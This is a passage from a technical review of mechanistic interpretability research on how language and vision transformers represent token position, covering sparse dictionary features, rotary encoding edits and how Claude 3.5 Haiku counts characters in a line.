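To test this, they selected the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, which made up between 3 and 10 percent of the model's heads. They removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key at "Sally" only inside these heads' QK circuits. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the features affect where the heads attend.

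The second question is how information about "Aunt" reached "Sally". A previous-token head carries it there. Most of the edges between the first "Aunt" and "Sally" connect an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "the last token was Aunt", and nearly all the strong edges pass through the same small set of heads. The main interaction in these heads' scores is between "first name" features at the query and features for titles before names, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the key.

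This prompt cannot show whether the heads attend to "Aunt" because it is a title or because it is the previous token. The prompt begins "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally", so at "Sally", a head that attends to titles and a head that attends to the previous token would both attend to "Aunt". The attribution does show that title features raise the score of "Aunt", but not how the head would behave if the nearest title were further away or if there were several.

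In "Uncle Bob and Aunt Sally", the titles "Uncle" and "Aunt" are at offsets 4 and 1 from "Sally". If the interaction between names and titles adds 6 to each title's attention score at "Sally", it favors neither. For "Aunt" to receive 95 percent of the attention that the two share, something else must make its score about 2.9 higher than that of "Uncle", and the offset is the obvious candidate.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they have so far ignored the effect of position. They note that "Sally" ought to attend to the most recent title when there are several, and leave the question for future work. The intervention they report for this prompt concerns the heads that copy "Sally", not the previous-token heads. The explanation based on names and titles is therefore plausible but incomplete, and it has less support than their explanation of the copying heads.

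They also don't disclose which position encoding Claude 3.5 Haiku uses. If Haiku uses learned position vectors, the residual stream contains position, and the feature or error terms should include its effect. If it uses rotary encoding, much depends on whether the published attributions include the rotation, which Kamath and colleagues don't say. Even in a rotary model, features might capture part of the effect, since Ruscio and colleagues found traces of absolute position in such models. The lack of positional features in the "Aunt Sally" account is therefore weak evidence about how these heads work.

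Feature attribution can represent the output of a previous-token head. In a variant of the prompt that contains "Aunt Mary Sue", the model has to continue "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The attributions show "Mary" features at the query interacting with "token after Mary" features at the key. "Token after Mary" describes a place in the text, but a dictionary can assign it a feature because an earlier head has written it into the residual stream. Features can likewise represent positions that the model computes itself, such as the number of characters in a line.

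### Feature tables that omit the rotation

Some analyses compute feature interactions directly from the weights, without a prompt. There are then no token positions, and the rotation that encodes position is easy to leave out. One set of tables takes this approach for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. It lists, for individual heads, the pairs of features with the largest query–key products, from a dictionary of about 16,000 features.

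Many features in head 7's table match themselves. The features for conditional phrases, legal terms and mathematical typesetting each have a product of around 0.3 with themselves, while many products between different features are negative. Head 0's table is harder to interpret. Its largest product, between the features for the Hall of Fame and numerical lists, is only about 0.1 in magnitude.

One calculation in the same analysis does include the rotation. It uses the dictionary's bias as a stand-in for the average stream vector and computes the bias's score with itself at a range of distances, which is the bias–bias term $b^\top M_\Delta b$. By this measure, head 0 looks mostly like a previous-token head, a pattern its feature table does not show, while the other heads' scores fall off more slowly with distance. This is an informal reading of one layer, but it fits what one would expect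 from the two-plane construction.

The numbers in such tables are products without rotation. Since $M_0 = M$, they are exact at offset 0, when a token attends to itself. They remain good approximations at other offsets as long as the planes involved have hardly turned. If two features are aligned in a plane that turns by 0.01 radians per token, that plane's contribution keeps 98 percent of its size at offset 20 and 54 percent at offset 100. By offset 314 its sign has reversed.

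The tables are therefore more trustworthy for content matching in slow planes than for anything that depends on fast planes. Urrutia and colleagues found that slow planes behave symbolically in Gemma-2-2B, which makes the matches in head 7's table credible over moderate distances. But the tables don't show which planes carry a given match, so the distance over which it holds is unknown.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, apply the same kind of product to three rotary models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For features $i$ and $j$ and one head in the next layer, they calculate

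$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} ,$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key that the two features would produce alone, and $d$ is the number of entries in each. The formula has no rotation, and Liu and Deng don't discuss its absence. Their derivation includes the bias terms, but the scores they analyse do not, so the main term of a previous-token head drops out.

They then apply softmax to each row, as if every feature in the dictionary were a separate token. They call a feature a query specialist if it gives more than 95 percent of this simulated attention to its top ten partners in at least one head. In Gemma-2-9B, 54 percent of features are query specialists, compared with 40 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 10 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. A feature is a key hub if its top ten queries give it more than 25 percent of their simulated attention on average. Only 6 percent of Gemma-2-9B's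 features are key hubs, and fewer in the other two models.

Simulated attention differs from real attention, where each key is a token with its own offset and combination of active features. A text activates far fewer features than the 16,384 in Gemma-2-9B's dictionary, and Liu and Deng acknowledge that competition against the whole dictionary is stricter than in a real text. A row of simulated scores shows which candidates a feature would favour if they were all at offset 0, which is impossible in a real text.

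They intervened in the real model, with its rotation intact. They removed a specialist feature from the stream at a token where it was active and measured how much the head's attention weights changed, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They then did the same with a non-specialist feature that had a vector of similar length at the same token. The specialist had the larger effect in 93 to 100 percent of pairs, with typical ratios from 43 to 2,161, depending on the model and layer. For key hubs, they measured the change in attention from later tokens. The hub had the larger effect in 88 to 98 percent of pairs, with typical ratios from 9 to 37.

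These results show that the scores identify features that influence a head, but not that those features direct attention to the partners listed in the table. Suppose ten partners share 95 percent of the simulated attention and all the others have equal attention scores. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, the ten must then have attention scores about 10 points above the rest, which normally requires a long query vector $q_i$. Rotation changes a vector's direction but not its length, so removing such a feature could change the attention scores substantially at any offset, even if the table listed the wrong partners. The comparison feature has a vector of similar length in the residual stream, but its query in that head may be much shorter.

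The tests also don't measure distance. For specialists, the KL divergence measures any change in the attention weights, regardless of which tokens gain or lose attention. For hubs, the average typically covers 50 to 80 later tokens, so a hub that attracts attention only from its neighbours could get the same result as one that attracts weak attention from distant tokens. A sharper test would check whether attention moves to or from tokens with the predicted features, and at which offsets.

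The scores do contain an indirect trace of position. In both Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls in a pattern that repeats every two layers. Liu and Deng attribute this to Gemma 2's alternation between layers whose heads can attend only within a local window and layers whose heads can attend to the whole text. Llama-3.1-8B does not show the pattern.

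## Which position features do sparse dictionaries find?

A feature-based attribution can represent a position only if the dictionary has a feature for it. GPT-2 is the easiest model to check because it adds position vectors to the residual stream at the start. Rotary encoding adds no such vectors, so any position feature in a rotary model's dictionary must reflect something the model has computed.

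### Position features at GPT-2's input

Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, studied a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features for the vectors that enter GPT-2 small's first layer. It was trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. Each vector is a token embedding plus a position vector, so they could run the autoencoder on every combination of token and position. They averaged each feature's activation over all tokens at each position and took the highest average as the feature's positional score.

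Only about 50 features score well. Most respond to a stretch of neighbouring positions regardless of the word there, and hardly any respond to both words and positions. The first few positions each have their own features, sometimes several, while later positions share features. Chughtai and Lau attribute the sharing to the similarity of neighbouring position vectors, because a sparsity penalty discourages having two features that point in almost the same direction. The vectors for early positions are further apart.

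Each feature covers a single stretch of the text because of the helix. Before the autoencoder sets negative values to zero, a positional feature's value rises and falls along the text almost like a sine wave, and only one crest goes above zero within 128 tokens.

Features this broad describe a previous-token head poorly. Suppose one is active from position 60 to 75. A query at position 70 activates it, and so do keys at 69 and 65. A list of feature pairs would show the same pair for both keys, and only the sizes of the terms could show which key the head attends to more. Chughtai and Lau add that even an accurate label for every feature would not describe how the features' vectors are arranged. In GPT-2, that arrangement lets a single matrix pick out offset 1.

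These features also fail on longer texts. Beyond position 128, features for early positions become active again, and content features activate on the wrong tokens. For example, a feature for arrows such as "->" activates on the token "leep". The reconstruction error becomes larger than that of a random vector of similar length. Chughtai and Lau note that dictionaries for Pythia, a family of rotary models, don't seem to have this problem. That makes sense if the stream of a rotary model contains no position vectors that are new to the dictionary.

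### Why position strains a sparse dictionary

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied a deeper layer of GPT-2 small, layer 8. They trained dictionaries of many sizes on texts of 64 tokens and found that the same three features were active most often.

| Feature | Share of tokens on which it is active |
|---|---|
| More active later in the text | about 40 percent |
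| More active earlier in the text, except at the first token | about 35 percent |
| First token | about 30 percent |

Only one token in 64 is a first token, so the third feature is mostly active where it should not be. Its activation at the first token is usually between 14.6 and 14.8. Elsewhere it is much smaller and follows no pattern that Gao and colleagues could interpret. They suspect interference from other directions in the stream.

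These dictionaries enforce sparsity with a rule called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. A feature for the name "Sally" takes up one of the $k$ places only when the text mentions a Sally, but position takes up a place at every token, because every token has a position. Dividing the text among 50 position features instead of 10 makes each one sparser, but one still has to be active at each token, and the dictionary needs more features.

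TopK can also remove some of the position signal. Gao and colleagues observe that the first two features in the table look as if they should be active more often, and think TopK probably removes their weaker activations. At those tokens, the missing part of the position signal would go into the reconstruction error.

The density of dense features comes from the model's activations in at least one late layer of Gemma 2 2B, a rotary language model, although some researchers have treated such features as a fault of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, defined a feature as dense if it is active on more than 10 percent of tokens. They removed the directions spanned by all of that layer's dense features and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number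 of ordinary features had no such effect.

Sun and colleagues also found that dense features tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite vectors. Gao and colleagues had seen such pairs in GPT-2 and suspected that optimisation had failed. Sun and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. A feature's activation cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two features to cover both directions along a line. A signal that runs from "early" to "late" could plausibly be split this way, using two dictionary entries for one quantity.

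### How many features does the first position use?

The first token is a special case because its activations are so large. The extreme values behind GPT-2's attention sink are an example of massive activations, which other models also have at the first token and sometimes elsewhere. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations concentrate 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in a middle layer's activations in a single direction.

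One feature along that direction would be enough to represent it, but a dictionary can also combine features that point in other directions. If the stream contains a component of 10 along the dominant direction, a feature that points exactly that way reconstructs it with an activation of 10. Two features that point 60 degrees to either side, also with activations of 10, contribute 5 each along the direction, and their sideways parts cancel. TopK limits how many features are active but does not penalize large activations, so training does not favor the single feature as long as the limit leaves room for the extra one.

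In the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, between 38 and 106 features share the dominant direction in this way, about 1 percent of each dictionary's working features. These features vary with the random starting point of training. In Llama, 62 of them are active almost exclusively at the first position, and only 3 percent have a close match in a dictionary trained from another starting point, compared with roughly half of all features across whole dictionaries. An analyst who found several dozen "first token" features in Llama would therefore have found a single signal that each training run divides differently.

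These features can also look far more important than they are. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions, and in GPT-2 an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another dictionary. In the four models where they checked, the sideways parts caused 88 to 100 percent of the damage. Removing one feature leaves the others' sideways parts with nothing to cancel them, and the resulting error worsens the predictions.

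A small penalty on the size of activations favors the single aligned feature, which has a total activation of 10, over the pair, which has a total of 20. In GPT-2, this kind of penalty raised the share of recurring features among the top 50 from 6 to 95 percent, with almost no loss of sparsity or reconstruction accuracy. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards has a similar effect.

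A difference in preparation probably explains the apparent conflict with Gao and colleagues, who kept finding the same first-token feature in GPT-2. They scaled every activation to the same length before training, and Delisle and Tan report that normalisation greatly weakens the effect in other dictionaries.

A simpler precaution is to leave the first position out of the data, which works in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, this cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent. But in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7 percent, so the massive activations there can't be confined to the first token.

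The dominant direction also inflates the usual measure of a dictionary's quality, the share of variance it explains. The Qwen dictionaries explain 99.96 percent of the total variance but miss 33 percent of the variance outside that one direction. Such a dictionary could miss a position signal of ordinary size entirely without lowering its score on total variance. Gao and colleagues saw a related effect in GPT-2, where the first token is by far the easiest to reconstruct in relative terms. Yet in the layers with massive activations, replacing the stream with its reconstruction harms the prediction at that token more than predictions elsewhere.

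### Position in the dictionaries of rotary language models

The best evidence for rotary language models also comes from Sun and colleagues. They used the dictionaries of *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection that covers the layers of Gemma 2. For each dense feature, they projected the stream onto the feature's vector at every token of 5,000 texts. They calculated the rank correlation between this projection and the token's distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the text. They counted a feature as tracking position if it had a correlation stronger than 0.4 in either direction.

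Each of the three distances has some features that pass. Those that track position in a sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, and those that track distance from the start of the text occur throughout the model. The paragraph features are unaffected by newlines added only for formatting, which suggests they track real paragraph breaks. These position features are derived, like the count of characters in a line, because rotary encoding supplies only offsets. The features that track distance from the start are consistent with the traces of absolute position that Ruscio and colleagues found in other rotary models.

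The method can miss many position features. A rank correlation detects signals that rise or fall steadily, so a feature active only between positions 300 and 350 would score close to zero. It would also fail the density test, because it would be active on only about 5 percent of tokens in texts of 1,024 tokens. The method would probably miss many of GPT-2's layer-0 features for the same reasons.

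Sun and colleagues chose the projection instead of the feature's activation because they expected the direction to carry position even at tokens where the feature stays below its threshold. An attribution graph includes only active features, so it would omit the signal at those tokens.

Nobody appears to have published a count of token-position features in Gemma Scope, or in Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, to compare with the 50 in GPT-2. Sun and colleagues chart the types of dense feature by layer but explain fewer than half of the dense features.

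The reconstruction error at each position doesn't show whether a dictionary has captured position. *Gemma Scope* reports that, in a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error for attention outputs grows over roughly the first 100 tokens and then levels off, while the error for MLP outputs peaks near the tenth token. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct in GPT-2, and suggest that more features are present there. A longer context gives a token more content to represent, so the error could be larger late in the text even if the dictionary has captured position.

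### Learned position vectors in image models

*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that is missing for language, using four image models with learned position vectors and four with rotary encoding. The tokens are the 196 patches of a 14 by 14 grid over the image.

For each model with learned vectors, a dictionary of 3,840 features was trained on the residual stream after the first two layers. A search then picked out, for every place on the grid, the feature most selective for its row and the one most selective for its column. Because many places share a feature, the search found only 18 to 24 distinct features per model.

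The main model has 20 position features, ten for rows and ten for columns. Nine of the row features and nine of the column features each cover a band one or two patches wide, and together these bands cover the grid in order. A patch in row 1 and column 5 activates one row feature and one column feature. The bands stay in the same place across images and when the patches within an image are rearranged.

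These features are dense for the same reason as GPT-2's. They are active on 14 to 31 percent of tokens, while the typical feature in the dictionary is active on fewer than 0.5 percent. Of the 64 features the dictionary allows to be active per patch, roughly three to six are position features.

Mannes and colleagues measured how much position information the features carry by shuffling the content of the patches, leaving the position vectors in place, and training a linear probe to identify each patch's exact position. Chance accuracy was 0.5 percent. The probe was 99.7 percent accurate on the dictionary's reconstruction. Accuracy fell to 22.9 percent when the 20 features were set to zero, but only to 99.1 percent when 20 random features were zeroed instead.

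Random features are a weak comparison because most of them are rarely active, but comparing against features matched for how often and how strongly they are active gave the same result. Zeroing only the row features damaged the reading of rows and hardly affected columns, while zeroing only the column features did the reverse. The lost position information didn't return in any later layer.

A probe can recover information that the model never uses, so Mannes and colleagues also edited the positional features and measured how well three of the models classified images. They added the dictionary's reconstruction error back for each edit, so that only those features changed.

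| Edit to the positional features | Supervised | AugReg | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| Replace with those of the same patch in another image | 80.8 | 77.9 | 80.7 |
| Move to other patches of the same image | 56.0 | 53.7 | 49.3 |
| Set to zero | 61.5 | 56.6 | 65.2 |
| Set matched random features to zero instead | 76.6 | 75.3 | 79.1 |

Each column gives the percentage of images that one model classified correctly. The first replacement uses features from a different picture that encode the same position, and it barely lowers accuracy. Moving the features within a picture gives each patch the wrong position and lowers accuracy by 24 to 31 points more. In one image, the model then classified a coffee pot as a water jug, although the pixels were unchanged. All three models were less accurate with wrong position information than with none.

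### Position left in the dictionary's error

The 22.9 percent figure is for a stream rebuilt from the dictionary alone. Mannes and colleagues also zeroed the features but added back the reconstruction error, the part of the stream that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The probe then identified the exact position 67 percent of the time in the main model, and between 57 and 93 percent across the four models. Much of the position information the probe can read is therefore also present in the reconstruction error.

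It is less clear how much this remainder matters to the model. The model adds the same vector at a given position in every image, so a linear probe can recover the position from any consistent trace of that vector. Assigning the position vectors to the wrong patches at the input lowered the models' accuracy by dozens of points, but the probe still recovered positions almost perfectly.

A second measure is whether patches close together on the grid have similar vectors. Zeroing the features nearly destroyed this grid structure, with or without the error. Classification also remained 16 to 22 points worse with the error restored. The features therefore seem to hold most of the position information the classifier relies on, and the error holds a less organised copy.

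Even a copy of that kind complicates the attribution of query–key scores, because a head could use it to distinguish positions, and the effect would then appear in the unlabelled error terms.

### Rotary image models and the editing of rotations

Mannes and colleagues ran the same search on two rotary models and found no coordinate-like features. They measure a feature's selectivity by dividing its average activation in its strongest row by its average over the grid. A feature active in a single row scores 14, and one equally active in two rows scores 7. With learned position vectors, the chosen features average between 5.2 and 9.8, while none exceeds 3.4 in the rotary models.

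The stream of a rotary model can still contain position information. In one of these models, a probe after four layers could identify a patch's row 65.5 percent of the time, against 7.1 percent by guessing. The dictionaries are also less reliable here. Passing that model's stream through its dictionary raised the measure of grid structure, which has a maximum of 1, by up to 0.21, about three times the change in models with learned vectors. A better dictionary might find features that this one missed.

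Mannes and colleagues therefore edited the rotations. Each head in the larger models has 32 rotation planes, 16 that turn by the patch's row and 16 by its column. The edit replaces a plane's rotation with the identity. Doing this in every plane sets $R_{-\Delta}$ to the identity, so $M_\Delta$ becomes $M$ for every pair of tokens and each key gets the score it would have at offset 0. The edit doesn't change the head's weights, and it has no reconstruction error because it doesn't use a dictionary. One can apply it to a single axis, layer or head and undo it exactly.

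The table shows how often the probes named the correct row and column after four layers, in percent.

| Model | No edit: row | No edit: column | Row rotations off: row | Row rotations off: column | Column rotations off: row | Column rotations off: column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| naver ViT-B | 65.5 | 62.6 | 7.8 | 63.4 | 71.7 | 7.8 |
| reg1-gap ViT-B | 69.7 | 69.2 | 7.8 | 69.8 | 74.2 | 7.6 |
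| DINOv3 ViT-B | 75.4 | 77.2 | 8.2 | 70.3 | 81.7 | 8.3 |
| naver ViT-S | 36.0 | 50.2 | 7.8 | 49.7 | 31.0 | 7.9 |

Switching off one axis reduces its probe to chance accuracy but mostly preserves the accuracy of the other axis's probe. Switching off 16 random planes, tested in two of the models, reduced neither probe to chance.

Turning off every rotation removes all position information from these image models. A rotary language model would probably keep some, because its causal mask, which the image models lack, also helps write position into the residual stream. The same edit there would remove only the position applied inside the attention score.

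### How the edges of an image anchor position

Rotations supply only offsets, so information about a patch's absolute position, such as row 3, must come from something else, which seems to be the edges of the image. After four layers, the probes correctly located 95 to 100 percent of patches in an edge row or column, but only 14 to 56 percent of patches at the centre.

A patch at the edge has neighbours on one side only. A head that attends one row up would have to attend elsewhere in the top row, so its output there would differ from its output in every other row. A later head that attends one row up from the second row could then pick up that difference, and so on inwards. Mannes and colleagues didn't trace such a chain, but it would explain why accuracy falls steadily with distance from the edge.

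The models also have a few extra tokens that belong to no patch and receive no rotation, which could act as a fixed reference point. When attention to these tokens was blocked, edge patches were still placed correctly 72 to 91 percent of the time, so their placement does not depend entirely on the extra tokens. The tokens do contribute, since blocking them reduced accuracy further at the centre and removed four fifths of DINOv3's early grid structure.

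The beginning of a text is a comparable edge. Ruscio and colleagues found that absolute position affects attention most at the first few query positions. This fits the comparison, but in a language model the causal mask and the attention sink could produce the same pattern.

### How later layers rebuild position

A model with learned position vectors receives position only once, at the input, and cannot recover it after an edit removes it, whereas a rotary model applies its rotations again in every layer. When Mannes and colleagues switched off the rotations in only the first six of twelve layers, 50 to 71 percent of the grid structure had returned by the last layer. When they switched them off for nine layers, about a quarter returned in the two models they tested.

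Probes give a lower estimate of recovery than grid structure does. When only one axis was turned off for six layers, the probe for that axis regained 21 to 47 percent of what it had lost. Grid structure requires only that nearby patches resemble each other more than distant ones, which is easier to restore than each patch's exact row.

A few heads do much of the rebuilding, and most of these mainly restore one axis. In naver ViT-B, leaving head 6 without rotations in the later layers lowered the row probe's score by 5.2 points and the column probe's by 0.1. "Head 6" here means a group of six heads, one from each of six layers, because heads with the same number in different layers share no weights. In all three rotary classifiers, losing the group that rebuilt the most also harmed classification the most, lowering the score by 4.3 to 7.6 points. When the early layers kept their rotations,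 losing the same group lowered it by at most 1.2 points. What these heads compute remains unknown.

Mannes and colleagues also gave the heads rotations for shuffled positions, which are wrong but of a kind the heads saw in training. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the drops in accuracy don't simply reflect heads receiving queries and keys unlike those in training.

Only two models in the study share a training recipe, one that encodes position with learned vectors and one that uses rotations. Both classify images with 84.6 percent accuracy but differ in where position first appears, so the encoding probably causes the difference.

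One further model has both learned position vectors and rotations. With the rotations switched off, the probe could still read exact positions from the learned vectors in the stream, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 85.1 to 88.6 percent. But the model's own accuracy fell from 80.5 to 37.4 percent. The model therefore depended on the rotations even though position was available in the stream, where a dictionary might have found it.

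## How does a language model count the characters in a line?

Some of the dense features that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 track the distance from the last newline. The best-studied measure of this distance is the number of characters. A model has to compute it to continue text with a fixed line width, such as old emails and court rulings, where a line breaks when the next word would not fit.

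Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps this count. In one of their prompts, the lines have room for 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. A space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model predicts a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46, and the model writes it. The model has to compare its count with the line width and the length of the next word.

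### Ten features and one curve

Gurnee and colleagues took prose of many kinds, removed the newlines, and inserted new ones at the last word boundary that kept each line within a chosen width, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5. Haiku adapts to any of these widths by the third line. They could then easily compute the true character count at every token and average any activation over all tokens with the same count.

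In a crosscoder with 10 million features, ten features in the early layers have activations that rise and fall smoothly as the line fills up. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. For most character counts, two of these features are active at once. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the features locate a token less precisely towards the end of a long line.

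Dictionaries of different sizes produced features with nearly the same character ranges, whereas Llama's first-token features change from one training run to the next. Some features do split further. Three features all cover roughly 20 to 45 characters, but one is active at every line width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active on tokens near the end of the line.

A linear probe on the stream after layer 1 predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the mean stream vector for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions hold 95 percent of the variance among these means. Within those six dimensions, the means follow a twisting curve, which resembles a helix in the first three, rather than lying along one direction and growing longer with the count. Rebuilding the means from the ten features alone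 gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' own vectors.

The reason for the curve is probably the one suggested for GPT-2's helix, that it keeps neighbouring points apart without very long vectors.

Packing so many points into six dimensions has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The similarity between two counts falls as they move apart, drops below zero, and then rises again. A simplified case shows how this happens. Give each point on a circle one constant coordinate of 1 and two pairs of coordinates of length $\sqrt 2$, the first turning once around the circle and the second turning twice. The cosine similarity of two points separated by an angle $\theta$ is then

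$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}.$$

This is 1 at an angle of zero, falls to −0.25 at about 104 degrees, and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. With more dimensions, distant points could be closer to unrelated. In Haiku, a probe for one count therefore responds faintly to some distant counts.

### Does the model use the curve?

Two interventions suggest that the model uses the curve. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions that contain the curve from the residual stream at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, and changed little elsewhere. Such a deletion can also remove unrelated features that share the same directions. Gurnee and colleagues consider this less likely here because the count is present at nearly every token, which leaves little room for other features in those directions.

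The second intervention changes the count instead of removing it. At the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, the true count is 42. With $\mu_c$ for the mean vector at count $c$, they replaced the activation $a$ by

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

for a range of values of $c$. They made the change at three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, giving "also" a count 6 lower than "called" so that the two would agree. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. This is a single prompt, but the result is more specific than a deletion, because the text and its width stay the same and only the apparent count moves.

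### How the counting heads add up a line

The embeddings that enter the first layer contain the length of each token. To count the characters in a line, the model has to add up the lengths of all the tokens since the last newline. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention heads affect the count representation about four times as much as the MLPs, so they ignored the MLPs and studied the heads in the first two layers, numbered 0 and 1.

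In principle one head could do the whole job. Suppose it gives each token since the newline a fixed weight $\alpha$ and leaves the rest of its attention on the newline. Suppose also that its OV circuit writes nothing for the newline, and for any other token writes a vector proportional to the token's length $\ell_i$. After $j$ tokens the output has the size

$$\sum_{i=1}^{j} \alpha\,\ell_i = \alpha \times \text{count}.$$

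With $\alpha = 0.05$, this head would have no attention left to assign after 20 tokens. It would also write the count along a straight line, which gives poor resolution.

Haiku estimates the character count using several attention heads, each of which does part of the computation. For the first $s$ tokens of a line, a counting head attends only to the last newline, and $s$ differs from head to head. After that, the head spreads its attention over up to $r$ recent tokens. Its OV circuit then converts what the head attends to into an estimate, using an average token length of about 4 characters.

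| What the head attends to | How far into the line the token must be | Count the head writes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newline | No more than about $s$ tokens | About $4s$ |
| The newline and recent tokens | Somewhere in between | A mixture of the two guesses |
| Only recent tokens | At least $s + r$ tokens | About $4(s + r)$, corrected for the lengths of those tokens |

The correction lowers the guess if the recent tokens are shorter than average and raises it if they are longer.

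The archival version of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) describes head 1 of layer 0 (L0H1), which attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. While it attends to the newline, it promotes counts of 5 to 20 and suppresses counts of 30 to 80. Once it no longer attends to the newline at all, it defaults to a count of 40, assuming the line has about eight tokens of five characters each, including spaces.

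One of their sample lines is "a new nation, conceived in Liberty, and", from the Gettysburg Address. The table applies the description of L0H1 to this line, assuming that each word (with the space before it) and each comma is one token.

| Token | Tokens since the newline | True count | L0H1 attends to | Count L0H1 promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | Newline | 5 to 20 |
| new | 2 | 5 | Newline | 5 to 20 |
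| nation | 3 | 12 | Newline | 5 to 20 |
| , | 4 | 13 | Newline | 5 to 20 |
| conceived | 5 | 23 | Both | Between the two guesses |
| in | 6 | 26 | Both | Between the two guesses |
| Liberty | 7 | 34 | Both | Between the two guesses |
| , | 8 | 35 | Recent tokens | About 40, corrected |
| and | 9 | 39 | Recent tokens | About 40, corrected |

At "and", the last eight tokens include three short ones ("in" and the two commas) and three long ones ("nation", "conceived" and "Liberty"). The corrections for short and long tokens have opposite signs, so the guess should stay near 40, close to the true count of 39.

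The line "if it is to be, so be it" also has nine tokens, but only 24 characters. L0H1 starts from the same default of 40. Since every token has fewer than 4 characters, the correction promotes counts of 10 to 35 and suppresses those above 40.

L0H1 adds little information on longer lines, because its attention pattern at the twentieth token is much the same as at the tenth and its default estimate is still 40 characters. Other heads attend to the newline for longer and can distinguish higher counts. Each layer-0 head writes almost along a straight line, but the lines point in different directions, so their sum forms a curve. The layer-1 heads work similarly, but they can also read the first estimate from the residual stream and refine it.

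Gurnee and colleagues measured how well this works by comparing the heads' summed output with the probe for each count and taking the best match as the prediction. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. One of the important layer-0 heads is a previous-token head, which the paper's plots of individual heads leave out.

### Tokens since the newline, and what they contain

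The count depends on content because the heads have to detect newlines and use each token's length. Token length matters mainly in the OV circuit, although most of the counting heads also attend somewhat more to long tokens.

The number of tokens since the newline is positional information, and it determines when a head stops attending to the newline. Gurnee and colleagues plot this dependence for several heads but don't trace it to a position encoding. In layer 0, some form of position information must be involved, because without it a head would give every newline in the text the same score and could not attend more to the latest one or stop attending to it after four tokens.

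A simple combination of position and content would produce the pattern. The following head is a construction, not one that Gurnee and colleagues report. Suppose that its scores are unaffected at offsets 0 to 4 but 10 points lower at all greater offsets, and that newlines get 6 extra points wherever they are. At the fourth token of a line, the newline is at offset 4 and gets

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 4} \approx 0.99$$

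of the attention. At the fifth token, it is at offset 5 and its score drops to −4. The five tokens of the line now share nearly all the attention equally. The head is always looking at the same short window, and the newline wins as long as it is inside. A wider window would postpone the switch, and a gradual decline instead of a sudden drop would give a period of mixed attention like that of L0H1.

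Haiku's position encoding is not public. If it is rotary, the number of tokens since the newline affects the counting heads' attention scores without being represented in the residual stream. In that case, the heads convert this token distance into an estimate of the character count and add it to the stream, where it can be detected with a dictionary. An attribution graph with frozen attention can show token-length features feeding the count features, but not why a head stopped attending to the newline after four tokens instead of twelve.

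### The "@@" illusion

Because the heads recognise the start of a line by its content, they can attend to the wrong characters. Gurnee and colleagues examined the important counting heads on ordinary text and found that some which normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to "@@" instead. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a file, "@@" encloses line numbers at the start of a line, and it can make sense to begin counting after them.

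They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, where it has no such meaning, and kept the line length the same. The insertion split the heads' attention between the previous newline and the "@@", and it disrupted the model's prediction of a newline.

To test whether any odd pair of characters has this effect, they inserted 180 pairs in the same places, half of them a repeated character. Without an insertion, the model gives the newline a probability of 0.79. Most pairs lowered this moderately and left the newline as the top prediction. Repeating a character made no clear difference. The few pairs that lowered the probability sharply were "@@", ">>", "}}", "||", ";|", two backticks, and a backtick followed by a comma. Most look like code or delimiters.

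Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention also tended to lower the newline's probability more. This correlation supports the account, but a pair such as "}}" could also change the prediction by making the text look like code. Restoring the heads' original attention while leaving the pair in place would test more directly whether the shift in attention causes the drop.

The illusion also works when the model is asked to compare the lengths of two texts. If the part of one text after the "@@" is longer than the other text, the model picks the other text as the shorter one, as it would if it measured from the "@@".

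### Do other models count in the same way?

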